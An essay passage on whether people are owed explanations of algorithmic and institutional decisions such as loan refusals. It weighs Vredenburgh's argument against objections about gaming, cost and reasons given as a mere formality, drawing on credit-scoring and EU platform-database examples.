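The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the best-known moral case for these rights in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Banks, employers and public agencies have great power over people's lives, and most people can't avoid dealing with them. Vredenburgh argues that people therefore have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to the people who make decisions about them.

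People need explanations from institutions both before and after a decision. Before a decision, someone who knows the rules can plan around them, for example by paying off a debt before applying for a loan. Afterwards, they can find out whether the institution made a mistake or treated them unfairly, and hold it responsible. To do both, they need to know which rule led to the decision and what the rule is supposed to achieve, since a bank can apply a bad rule correctly. Vredenburgh concludes that this interest is important enough to give institutions a duty to explain, unless the duty would be too burdensome.

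*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer group BEUC, argues that people who don't know why an algorithm refused them can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), on the website of Austria's Sozialministerium, calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court.

Expert audits don't replace explanations to applicants, because the two find different mistakes. An auditor with the bank's records can discover that a program refuses too many people from one district, which no single applicant could see. But the auditor doesn't know that the debt on someone's file belongs to a stranger with the same name. The applicant can catch that mistake if the bank tells her that the debt counted against her.

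The appeal figures partly support Vredenburgh. They show that objecting often works and that most people don't do it, but not that better explanations would lead more people to object or help them win. Explanations could even discourage appeals, since a convincing excuse can persuade people to accept a decision they had good grounds to fight. A trial could test this by randomly varying the reasons in refusal letters, then comparing how many of the people the company wrongly refused appeal, and how many succeed.

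### Gaming, cost and empty reasons

Institutions often object that people who know the rules will game them, and this sometimes happens. American credit scores used to rise when someone became an authorised user of another person's well-kept credit card, and companies began selling strangers places on such accounts. FICO, which produces the most widely used scores, changed its formula to reduce the effect. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, reports a large field experiment in Kenya in which a phone app paid people according to how they used their phones. When people knew the rules, those designed to account for how hard each behaviour was to fake worked better than ordinary ones.

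The risk that people will game a rule once it is explained seems to depend on what the rule measures. If a lender tells an applicant that she would get a loan with €2,000 less debt, and she pays off that amount, the explanation has done no harm because she is now a safer borrower. The risk is greater when the rule relies on something easy to fake, such as the words in a post or the hours at which someone uses a phone. Lawmakers can also make exceptions, as in the Digital Services Act, which does not require platforms to send reasons to people who post deceptive commercial content in bulk. The American credit industry has given reasons for refusals for about fifty years and still relies on scores, which is fairly good evidence that explanations don't make scoring useless.

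The effort required of institutions is harder to assess, because hearing an objection takes far more work than giving a reason. A program that has just calculated a score can list the factors behind it with almost no extra work, but a qualified person has to spend time on each complaint, and 165 million complaints are a serious burden even for large companies. That is a better argument for simple procedures in minor cases than for saying nothing. Failing to give a usable reason also makes work for others, who in CK's case included a regulator, several courts and an expert.

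The best-supported objection is that institutions will give reasons as a formality. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" was an example. Large platforms must also file their statements of reasons in a public EU database, and Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days. They found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's design and that a remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent. X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies. Database entries are indirect evidence because they are not the messages users receive, but they show that a legal duty can produce hundreds of millions of reasons without making them reliable.

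Regulators could check a bank's stated reasons much as researchers check a language model's, by changing the input. If a bank says that €2,000 less debt would have changed its decision, or that it ignored the applicant's postcode, an inspector can change that one detail and run the application again. The bank would not have to reveal its formula, a trade secret, to the applicant. The method is harder to use when a loan officer makes the final decision, because the officer may remember the original application or guess that the altered one is a test.
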